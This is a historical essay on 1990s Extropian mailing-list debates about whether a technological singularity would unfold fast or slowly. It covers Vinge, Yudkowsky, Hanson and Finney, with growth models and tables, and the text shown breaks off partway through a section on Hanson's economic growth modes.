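# Early Extropian disputes over how fast a singularity would unfold

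## The Extropians, Vinge's essay and the meanings of a fast singularity

The Extropians were a loose group of technological optimists, centered in California, who spent the 1990s arguing about life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Many of them expected machines, or technologically altered people, to surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Some thought the world would change beyond recognition in the days or weeks after that, while others thought it would take decades, perhaps a century. People now call the fast version a "hard takeoff" and the slow version a "soft takeoff".

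The Extropians grew up around a magazine, *Extropy*, whose name was meant as the opposite of entropy. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain, and a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow launched it in the late summer of 1988 with a first run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Most members were radical libertarians, and Goertzel, who knew several of them, thought this mix of politics and technology made the movement unique. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the discussions, thought the list was perhaps the most important thing that More's Extropy Institute ran. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) says that such online conversations were, at their best, in some respects far ahead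 of anything in print, but that the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". Bostrom remembered Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, the programmer Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson as being among the thoughtful regulars.

A web archive of the Extropians list, generated in November 2002, still has messages from 1996 onward with their senders and dates. The most concentrated record of the debate is on Hanson's university web pages. In 1998 Hanson thought that talk about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea, so he invited 34 people to comment on the concept that Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, had set out in a 1993 essay and in talks and interviews. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and the debate continued on the list from September 6 to 20, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion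 of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). The same site has *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

Vinge's essay builds on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

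The famous passage in this argument gives no figure for how long a machine would need to design its successor, or how much better the successor would be. It also leaves open whether the next round of design would be easier or harder, so an explosion with ten years between generations would satisfy every premise.

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Extropians argued over a later essay, a talk he gave in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In that talk, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he gave the name Singularity to the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he named four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together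 with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or people might use biology to improve the human brain directly.

All but the biological route depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady pace for decades. Vinge used that trend to forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

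Vinge gave two reasons for expecting rapid change afterwards. The first adds a claim about time to Good's loop. Greater intelligence would drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The second is that machines could run simulations much faster than humans. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through "what if's" in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

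The simulation argument is a good reason to expect a faster world eventually, but it is a much weaker guide to the transition, because it compares two regimes without showing how long it takes to get from one to the other. Humans could imagine consequences for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, let alone built a factory, so the rise of humankind, taken literally, is a precedent for a very slow start. Vinge thought the runaway would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far", but when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, he admitted he could offer only analogies. For change within hours, he cited a story by the novelist Greg Bear.

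Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind run at a higher clock speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality. He suggested that running a dog's mind very fast might never produce a human insight. The distinction matters for speed because extra hardware could produce the weak form, while the strong form requires someone or something to discover a better design. Design is also the obstacle in Vinge's scenario of a future without a singularity. Nobody manages to automate the design work that further hardware improvement requires, so performance curves level off in the early 2000s, and the world ends up with very powerful machines that never "wake up".

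### When it starts and how long it takes

The window from 2005 to 2030 is a forecast of when superhuman intelligence arrives, not of how long the transformation would then last. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) also addressed only the arrival. It compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware and argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. A person could accept that date and expect the transformation to take a week or to last until 2130. Someone who thought superhuman AI was two centuries away could still expect it to transform the world within hours.

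The Extropians often used the word "timing" for both questions, and separating them took effort; one thread in the 1998 discussion has the subject line "Clarifying Timing Claims". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) later treated speed as a separate dimension. He observed that almost any type of singularity might run on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. It might also be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy moving together.

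How fast a singularity seems also depends on whose time is being measured. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young list member who would become the best-known advocate of a hard takeoff, proposed a pamphlet titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, replied that the date was very uncertain, and added a point about subjective time. If everyone thought and lived ten times as fast, progress might come ten times faster by the calendar but would be no faster than before for the people living through it. A singularity made of sped-up human minds could therefore look violent to anyone left outside it and quite ordinary to those inside.

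### Unpredictable is not the same as fast

Bostrom's contribution to the symposium distinguished three claims that people made under the name "singularity". *Verticality* is the claim that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people today can foresee almost nothing beyond some date. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear which he included in the definition. This left open whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two claims came true and the third failed.

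Sandberg had similarly distinguished three meanings, two of which imply no particular speed. The *transcension* is a passage into something more than human, through augmentation or through uploading, which means copying a mind from a brain and running it on a computer. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which things get too strange to foresee. The third meaning, the *inflexion point*, is the middle of an S-shaped curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. A technology that stood at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of its final level in successive decades would advance fastest around 50 percent and more slowly after that.

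The prediction horizon caused the most trouble. The argument for it is that forecasters cannot predict a future shaped by minds much smarter than their own, which applies equally whether those minds take a week or a hundred years to shape it. Finney noticed this in 1996, pointing out that people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activity incomprehensible, even though the change took millennia. Fast change can also be predictable. Bacteria that double every twenty minutes can overrun a dish overnight, and a biologist can predict roughly when.

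Vinge himself leaned toward unpredictability when he explained the name. In an interview by Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, he told *Wired* that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Yudkowsky described how the word came to imply speed in a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000 and that he reposted to the list the next year. According to Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, Vinge had borrowed the word from the center of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. Others then tried to calculate a date by extending graphs, such as by estimating when computers would match the raw processing power of the brain. Still others, Yudkowsky half-seriously among them, asked what would happen afterwards. If computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, then once computers do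 it, the next doubling might take one year, the one after that six months, and the next three. People mixed the two ideas together, and soon any graph that rose to infinity counted as evidence for a singularity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which fitted a curve reaching infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with smarter minds.

Yudkowsky's account is a partisan insider's, since he wanted "singularity" to refer again to greater-than-human intelligence. But Finney's message supports it. By 1996 some list members already took the singularity to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, and others took it to mean a point beyond which people could not comprehend the future.

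### Jumps, growth rates and runaway curves

Even people who were clearly talking about speed could mean several things by "faster." The table shows an economy that starts at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| One-time doubling in year 2, then 2% again | 100 | 102 | 208 | 212 | 216 | 221 |
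| Growth of 10% from year 2 onward | 100 | 102 | 112 | 123 | 136 | 149 |
| Growth rate that doubles every year | 100 | 102 | 106 | 115 | 133 | 175 |

The one-time doubling looks the most dramatic for years, but it changes only the level, and growth afterwards is as slow as before. The economy growing at 10 percent overtakes it in year 11 and stays ahead. Steady growth at either 2 or 10 percent is *exponential*, which strictly means only that the doubling time stays constant, at about 35 years for 2 percent and a little over 7 years for 10 percent. In the bottom row the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is *faster-than-exponential* growth.

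The effect of quicker thinking on growth depends on what the thinking is used for. If a firm's designers start to think twice as fast and they design houses to order, the firm might get twice as many designs a year, a one-time jump in output. If their ideas raise everyone's productivity by some percentage each year, twice as many ideas could mean a higher growth rate. The doubling time begins to shrink only if the ideas also make the designers quicker, and by enough. Feedback alone does not guarantee that. Finney pointed out that engineers already used each generation of computers to build the next one, and that this loop had produced ordinary exponential progress.

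Sandberg's overview gives the standard formula, in which the stock of knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date. When φ is 2, for example, the doubling time is 1/(2*gX*), so it halves whenever *X* doubles. This is the pattern in Yudkowsky's series, where successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

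Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe that growth would actually become infinite. Such a curve can still describe growth well for a long time before something outside the model interrupts it. World population roughly followed one until the 1970s.

The shape of a growth curve also doesn't determine how long the growth takes. Something that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold in ten days, even though its growth was only exponential. World population grew faster than exponentially for centuries, but people didn't generally consider that growth sudden.

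### Hard and soft takeoff

Today a hard takeoff usually means a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence in hours to months, and a soft takeoff means the same passage over years, decades or a century. Both terms seem to come from Vinge. The earliest traceable text in which he uses both is a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list on September 16, 1998. In that message, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) divided the future into three cases for planning purposes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He also reduced his thesis to two propositions, neither of which mentions speed: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress would then be harder to understand.

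Vinge must have used at least one of the terms earlier, because Hanson's comment for the symposium, written before the list discussion began, already attributes the phrase "soft take-off" to him and gives its length as "about a century". The phrase does not appear in Kelly's interview, which is the obvious place to look because it shares the words "completely unknowable" with Hanson's comment. It is still unknown where Vinge used the phrase.

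He put numbers on the terms only later. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, slides for a conference that September, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with its start and finish open to debate. A hard takeoff would be over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and would come without obvious warning signs. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a transition lasting years would leave people time to influence how it turned out. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, quite possibly beyond any rational planning. In the slides, he recommended work on amplifying human intelligence partly because it could let researchers keep up with the transition, even though it might not slow it.

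## Nanotechnology, runaway computing and the Spike, 1994 to 1997

An early round of the dispute, in 1994, was about nanotechnology rather than computers. Molecular nanotechnology is hypothetical manufacturing by machines that place individual molecules and can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). The idea had an organized following. Vetter (1994) reports in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* that more than 70 senior associates of the Foresight Institute attended a workshop that October where Drexler and others spoke.

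### Would nanotechnology arrive suddenly?

That year *Extropy* published a forum on "nanarchy", an imagined system of automated police and defense. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* names Hanson, Drexler, Finney, Nick Szabo and Dinkelacker as participants. In *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson described the piece as part of an email debate. He doubted that a nanotechnology transition would be as sudden as Drexler feared, and he feared attempts to solve politics by creating "nano-robots to rule us all".

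Those two worries are connected. If one group could go from a first working machine to overwhelming production in a few weeks, nobody else would have time to respond, and people might want to set up automatic defenses beforehand. If the transition took decades, rivals could copy the technology and governments could change their laws.

Machines that copy themselves make a sudden transition imaginable. If a one-gram machine copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, the machines would weigh more than a tonne after 20 days and more than a million tonnes after 40. If each round of copying took a year, they would take 20 years to reach the first tonne.

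Drexler gave further reasons in a later book, *Radical Abundance*, which Hanson (2013) reviewed in *My Critique Of Drexler*. Drexler wrote that rivals in nuclear weapons, satellites and computer chips had usually reached the same threshold years apart. With nanotechnology, the last stage of development and scaling up might happen so quickly that a lead of that length would create a much wider gap in capability. Drexler also expected an "accelerating upward spiral of capabilities", in which change could spread at the speed of digital media.

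Hanson gave reasons for doubt on the Extropians list in September 1996, in an argument with Dan Clemmensen, one of its most radical forecasters. Clemmensen expected nanotechnology to make it cheaper to produce almost anything locally than to ship it, so that anyone with a design, some matter and some energy could drop out of the global economy. Hanson replied that raw production efficiency did not drive the economy, because firms also had to invent products, retool for them and market them. He thought production, including its labor, accounted for only about 15 percent of US GDP. If that figure is right, free production would let the same effort yield about 18 percent more (1 divided by 0.85). The economy would get that gain once, and its growth rate need not change afterwards.

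Clemmensen suggested that people might come to invent and market things informally, the way cooks trade recipes. Hanson accepted that good free designs might eventually become widespread, but he thought much else could have changed by then, and private designs might still be far better and worth paying for. A life of ease outside the economy would also require intelligent machines, which early nanotechnology would not provide.

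Clemmensen then asked what would limit the speed of change, since nanotechnology would obviously help people to make better nanotechnology. "Of course there are feedback mechanisms," Hanson answered, but they implied "only change at some speed". He said people would still need time and intelligence to imagine, design, test, tune and market some very complex machines.

Hanson allowed for an exception in a later list post, *Social Implications of Nanotech*. He wrote that a manufacturing plant able to copy itself within a year could give its first owner a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on manufacturing costs just beforehand, and its suddenness on how long the plant took to copy itself. In the same discussion, Hanson added that self-copying machines might cost much more to design and build than ordinary general-purpose ones. In that case, many ordinary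 machines might already be in use when the first self-copying one appeared, so its arrival would change much less.

Hanson put the objection more bluntly in his 2013 review. He wrote that Drexler had argued with great care that advanced nanotechnology was possible, but had offered no argument that it would come suddenly, beyond the fact that people who had it could do many things quickly. Jets can circle the world in a day or so, but that never meant that the first nation with any industry could conquer the world. Hanson guessed that researchers had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance to full nanotechnology in 27 years, without noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. This estimate is weak evidence because it assumes that the pace will stay steady, which is the point in dispute. Drexler also rejected this measure of progress, arguing that most of the work funded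 as "nanotechnology" had been materials science.

Hanson is more convincing about the years before a working self-copying machine exists, but Drexler's fear is more reasonable about the weeks after. Much depends on who does the designing. In 1999 Yudkowsky, who expected much faster change than Hanson did, still thought that a sudden takeover using nanotechnology would require at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory might manage it only if AI could already do part of the design work when the breakthrough came.

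### Computers that speed up their own research

By then Yudkowsky had been arguing for three years that computers would take over such work and then get faster at it. On November 18, 1996, he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" to the list in *Sites*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled finding Vinge's remark that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" in a library copy of *True Names*, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He published the essay a few months later. He kept revising it, and a reader who commented on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than 2000. The long passage that Hanson quoted to the list in September 1998 predates any version that reader found.

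In that passage Yudkowsky started from the fact that computer performance doubled every couple of years while the researchers' brains stayed the same. He estimated that at that rate computers would match humans around 2035. If human-equivalent computers then took over the research, their first doubling would take two years. Each doubling would double their thinking speed, so the next would take half as long. An unlimited number of doublings would therefore fit into four years.

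Ten days after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky sent a shorter version to someone whose praise of nanotechnology he had read about in *Fortune*. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), he used a doubling time of eighteen months, which shortens the runaway to three years in total. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and current computing power at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the three-year runaway gives a date close to Yudkowsky's 2025. A later version, quoted by the blogger Papworth, gave 2021.

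The predicted date changed considerably from version to version, but the length of the runaway stayed at twice the first doubling time. The argument therefore separates two questions that list members often confused, since estimates of the brain's power affect when the runaway begins but not how long it lasts.

Four years would count as a soft takeoff by today's definition, but it would hardly feel like one toward the end. After three and a half years the computers would be only eight times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then double seven more times, a further 128-fold increase, in less than six months.

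That result depends on the loop. Finney (1998) made a milder argument, in which total computer power kept growing at its usual rate until it exceeded all human brainpower by thousands, then millions, then billions of times. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even granting all this, the doubling time would be about two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's singularity. An economy that doubled every two years would still be extraordinary, growing by 41 percent a year and a thousandfold in twenty years, but people would have those twenty years to react.

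### Does each doubling get harder?

Hanson discussed the recursive version on September 18, 1998. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then tried to identify its assumptions. Yudkowsky's model seemed to make the speed of hardware progress depend on how much computation went into research, but Hanson could not tell whether that meant the computation of all humanity or only that of people working on computer hardware.

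If it meant all humanity, history contradicted the model. For most of history the population grew a great deal while computer hardware did not improve at all. Since 1930 the population had tripled, but hardware doubling times had not changed to match. Hanson also wondered why the model should leave out the computation in animal brains.

If it meant only hardware researchers, Hanson saw a different problem. Their number had risen over the previous half century, but he did not think doubling times had changed in proportion. He asked the list whether anyone had figures, which economists later collected. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large computer research program in 1700 would have achieved much.

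These examples do not quite match Yudkowsky's scenario, because Hanson was thinking of more researchers and Yudkowsky of researchers who think faster. Twice as many people often get in one another's way or have to wait for the same result. A team whose members all think twice as fast has less of that trouble, at least until it has to wait for a factory or a physical test. But if chip research needed more and more engineers to keep the doubling time the same, then each doubling was harder than the last, and Yudkowsky's series does not account for that.

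A simple calculation, which extends the model and does not come from Yudkowsky or Hanson, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose each doubling of speed takes *h* times as much research work as the one before. The computers work twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *h*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the whole series takes 4/(2 − *h*) years, provided *h* is less than 2.

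| Work needed, relative to the previous doubling (*h*) | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never ends |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 67 years | never ends |

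The top row shows Yudkowsky's argument. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the runaway still happens, but takes eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and doublings still take two years, as they did with human engineers. If each takes more than twice as much, progress gets slower and slower, even though every generation of computers helps to build the next.

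Hanson's question about researchers is a way to estimate *h*. If the doubling time stayed at two years while the effort behind each doubling grew by half, *h* would be about 1.5. This estimate can only be rough, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling their speed.

Damien Sullivan, another list member, thought that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the present. Yudkowsky had written of "constant, unenhanced minds", but engineers already used programs to lay out chips and to simulate them before they were built. Finney had pointed to the same loop. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have produced current chips in two years, or perhaps at all, without the previous generation. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computing with all the world's thinking, since people spend most of their brainpower on seeing, talking, dealing with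 office politics and the like. He thought it fairer to compare an Intel engineer's thinking about chips with the power of the computers on that engineer's desk. Sullivan expected computers to keep taking over more of the work. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he wrote. "I don't see why."

The steady doublings of the past came from such a loop, but the engineers in it still worked at human speed, so the doublings don't show that a loop could never produce an explosion. If a chip takes 24 months to design, with 18 months of human work and 6 of computation, computers that are twice as fast cut the total to 21 months. Further doublings cut it to 19.5 and then 18.75, but never below 18. If computers did all the design work, that limit would disappear, and past experience with partly automated design would be a poor guide, though factories and physical tests might then impose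 another limit.

### "Illustration" or lower limit?

Yudkowsky answered Hanson the same day and gave up most of the model. He wrote that the passage was an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument for explosive growth, and that a "Recursive Moore's Law" was not plausible as an actual scenario. He said nobody had justified assuming that the eighteen-month doubling would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers.

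Yudkowsky had already described the arguments as "totally implausible" in his letter of November 1996, so it would be unfair to call this a retreat under pressure. He thought they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

He still claimed that the scenario was a "least-case argument", meaning that actual progress would be at least as fast, and this claim is harder to defend. The scenario left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed, and he expected each of these to make progress faster. He wrote that anyone who worked with positive feedback, from evolutionary biologists to marketers of competing standards, would say that it "vastly speeds things up".

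But a lower limit also has to hold when things go badly, and the scenario leaves out everything that might slow the computers down, including problems that get harder, the need for factories, and experiments that can't be sped up. Every row of the table includes positive feedback, yet progress still slows in the bottom row. Yudkowsky could reasonably argue that better thinking might outweigh all of this. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not said by how much better thinking would speed up progress, and he gave no figure in his reply.

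Yudkowsky believed that, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with greater-than-human scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. His confidence depended much more on an AI that could improve its own design than on hardware doublings. He and Hanson were disputing such self-improvement in another thread that month.

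### The Spike and the receding date

Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer and critic, called the singularity "the Spike" in his 1997 book *The Spike*, after the shape of a graph on which technological progress rises gently, bends upward and finally looks almost vertical. The curve is continuous, however steep it gets. Each year's change builds on the year before, and people living through the Spike would see change speed up without any single moment when a new world began.

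"Spike" describes the process more clearly than "singularity", which suggests a point where everything breaks down. It is less useful for predicting a date, because the place where a curve seems to turn vertical can depend on where the graph ends. Something that doubles every ten years grows a thousandfold in a century, and half of the total rise comes in the last decade. If the graph is extended from 2000 to 2050 and rescaled to fit, the apparent spike also moves from 2000 to 2050. A curve can turn vertical at a date that doesn't depend on where the graph ends only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in Yudkowsky's essay.

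Clemmensen and Yudkowsky both appear in Broderick's book, and in October 1997 they discussed on the list which of them came across as more radical. Clemmensen said he did, because he had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would occur within a decade. Yudkowsky disagreed, adding a smiley. He wrote that they both thought it could happen at any time, and that the final step from the Web to the singularity could take "considerably less than two weeks" if any protein-making machines were connected to the Web. A mind on the network could presumably use such machines to build things in the physical world. This was much faster than the three or four years he had given in his essay, and he offered no calculation for it.

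When the discussion turned to dates the next day, Yudkowsky said he now thought 2008 was the most probable year, using his "oddest calculating method yet". He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the estimated date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier for every year that passed. If that continued, the estimated date would match the current year in 2007 or 2008, halfway between 1995 and 2020. He found this "strangely compelling", perhaps because it sounded "so meta".

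Finney had seen the opposite pattern, in which the singularity always stayed about 20 to 30 years in the future, as AI had since the 1950s. He thought this was because people can guess what technology will do over the next ten years but have no idea what it will do beyond twenty, so they tend to put their wonders safely in the period just after that. He also asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted a singularity in 2035.

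Yudkowsky's line had only two points, one of them uncertain, so there was no real trend to extend. He had lent out his books and was working from memory when he credited the 2035 figure to the roboticist Hans Moravec and dated it to 1980 or perhaps 1984. Finney checked Moravec's *Mind Children*, published in 1988, and found two dates. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Those dates were 22 and 42 years after the book's publication.

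They also disagreed about whether hardware would keep improving. Finney expected computer technology to "hit a big wall" within ten years because engineers could not keep shrinking silicon features indefinitely. Voltage could drop only so far, and at a fixed voltage smaller parts mean stronger electric fields. He wrote that the speed of sewing machines had also once seemed to grow exponentially, until it reached a limit. Yudkowsky's reply began with "Yawn" and listed copper circuits, quantum transistors, nanotechnology and parallel processing, among other ways around the problem. Finney answered that some of these had nothing to do with the limits of silicon, and that the more exotic ones were unlikely to become commercial products in time. He also warned about extrapolation in general, citing the writer G. Harry Stine, who in 1961 had extended the curve of the fastest speed humans had traveled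 and found that it would become infinite in 1982.

Finney did not expect the computing performance that a given sum could buy to keep doubling every two years, which would have meant five doublings by 2007, but it did. Clock speeds stopped climbing around the mid-2000s, partly because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but they kept improving chips in other ways. Finney did better than his opponents on the date of the singularity, since 2006 and 2008 both passed without one.

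The limits that worried him affect how fast a takeoff would go as well as when it would start. If hardware stopped improving before computers could match human researchers, Yudkowsky's series of doublings would never begin. If it stopped when computers were a thousand times faster than that, the series would end after ten doublings. Those could take anywhere from four years to most of a lifetime, depending on how much harder each doubling was than the last.

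## Hanson's economic history of growth, 1998

While Yudkowsky and Finney argued about computers, Hanson asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power did. Consumption per person doubled about every 35 years, while computing power doubled about every two. In 1998 Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, wrote two papers on the question and had drafts of both online by early June. He explained in one why growth tends to stay slow, and in the other he forecast growth much faster than any on record.

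### Impatience, wealth and the year 2150

In March, Hanson (1998) first suggested to the list, in *Why growth may stay slow*, that better technology might hardly change growth rates. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published in the June issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, presented the full model, which treated growth as the outcome of a market for investment capital.

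Capital in this model means anything that helps make what people want, including a musician's skills. People can use capital to make goods or more capital, and the savings rate is the share used to make more capital. Technology provides a list of possible projects, ranked from most to least profitable. Investors work down the list until the next project pays too little to be worth the wait, and the last project they fund sets the market rate of return.

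Hanson assumed that people discount the future by about 3 percent a year, which halves the value of a benefit every 23 years. He thought people had evolved to discount at roughly this rate because a child, one generation later, shares only half of a parent's genes. People who expect to be richer later also want more compensation for waiting, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. On a standard assumption about how much less, the return they demand is 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption per person. That rate was about 2 percent in 1995, so the model gives a return of 5 percent.

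Growth in turn depends on how much people save and on what their investments return to everyone, including those who paid nothing. Let *s* be the savings rate and *i* the share of the total return that the investor keeps. Hanson's equations then combine into a short formula for the required return *r*:

*r* = (*p* − *n*) / (1 − *s*/*i*)

Here *p* is the 3 percent discount rate and *n* is population growth, which was then 1.4 percent a year. Total economic growth is *r* multiplied by *s*/*i*. The table applies the formula with population growth held at 1.4 percent.

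| Savings relative to the investor's share (*s*/*i*) | Required return per year | Total growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 68% (the 1995 estimate) | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 90% | 16% | 14% | 5 years |
| 99% | 160% | 158% | 5 months |

In the upper rows, which show Hanson's slow mode, people will save a great deal more for a slightly better return. Better technology gives investors more projects worth funding, so they save more, but the return stays close to what they require given their impatience. In the bottom rows, which show what Hanson called the fast mode, people already save almost as much as they can. The world's wealth, rather than impatience, then limits growth, so any improvement in the available projects directly raises returns and speeds up growth.

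He estimated *s*/*i* at 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. That is a rise of about 20 points a century, so the remaining 32 points would take another 160 years. On this basis he thought the economy might reach the fast mode around 2150.

In the journal's peer commentary, Bostrom objected that the date came from three data points, not counting one for 1750 that Hanson called very crude, and asked about the margins of error. Hanson did not dispute this. He had offered the figures mainly to show where the economy had been within the model, and he did not expect better data to follow a straight line.

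The trend is even weaker than Bostrom's objection suggests, because Hanson had no separate data on *s*/*i*. He calculated it by dividing total growth by the required return, so its rise is only another measure of the speedup in growth. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year. With these figures, Hanson's formula gives an *s*/*i* of about 65 percent, compared with about 71 percent on his straight line.

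### What a new technology would have to do

A new technology could bring the switch forward, but only by greatly raising the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. Improving the best projects would not be enough, because investors race to be first. If a new kind of car would return 5 percent if a company started on it now and 20 percent if everyone waited ten years, some company would start as soon as 5 percent looked acceptable, because no company can make the others wait. The higher return would be lost. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose dominance in operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but only after an open contest in which rivals had spent heavily to win that position.

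Hanson argued that the technology would have to improve almost every form of capital, or growth would run into a bottleneck. Generating electricity almost for free would have little effect at first, he wrote, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Cheap computers had not made it equally cheap to train people who understood both computers and the work they used them for. He also required that investments on balance benefit people who did not invest, and that population growth stay below about twice its rate at the time. No technology so far seemed to him to have met these conditions.

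When Hanson posted the short version in March, Clemmensen replied that the case for explosive growth depended on the productivity of technologists. If new tools made them more productive, technology would improve faster even without more investment. Hanson conceded that his argument did not imply slow productivity growth if productivity could rise very quickly while returns stayed low. The June model partly addresses this possibility, since people whose consumption is growing fast demand high returns. But it does not estimate how productive technologists could become, which was what Clemmensen wanted to discuss.

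Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would certainly be broad enough. Hanson agreed that both might have very wide uses, but he was more skeptical that early breakthroughs would quickly lead to advanced ones. Hanson's conditions are hard for a faster chip or a cheaper power plant to meet, but they are a much weaker objection to machines that can do any human job, because skilled people were the bottleneck in his example about computers.

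Another commentator, Billy Brown, suggested that nanotechnology might cut the price of a car to a few pennies while official growth figures rose only modestly. Hanson answered that a collapse in the price of most goods would show up as rapid growth, and that how fast prices would fall was the question at issue. Brown withdrew the objection.

### Three modes and the next one

On June 5, 1998, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that economic growth seemed to have come in a sequence of modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly steady rate. The current mode had a doubling time of 15 years. If history was a guide, the economy might switch within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years.

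Hanson kept revising the paper behind this claim, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), and the numbers changed a good deal. The detailed figures below are from the version of May 3, 2000. He took 54 estimates of world product, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long, and looked for a few steady growth rates that together would reproduce them.

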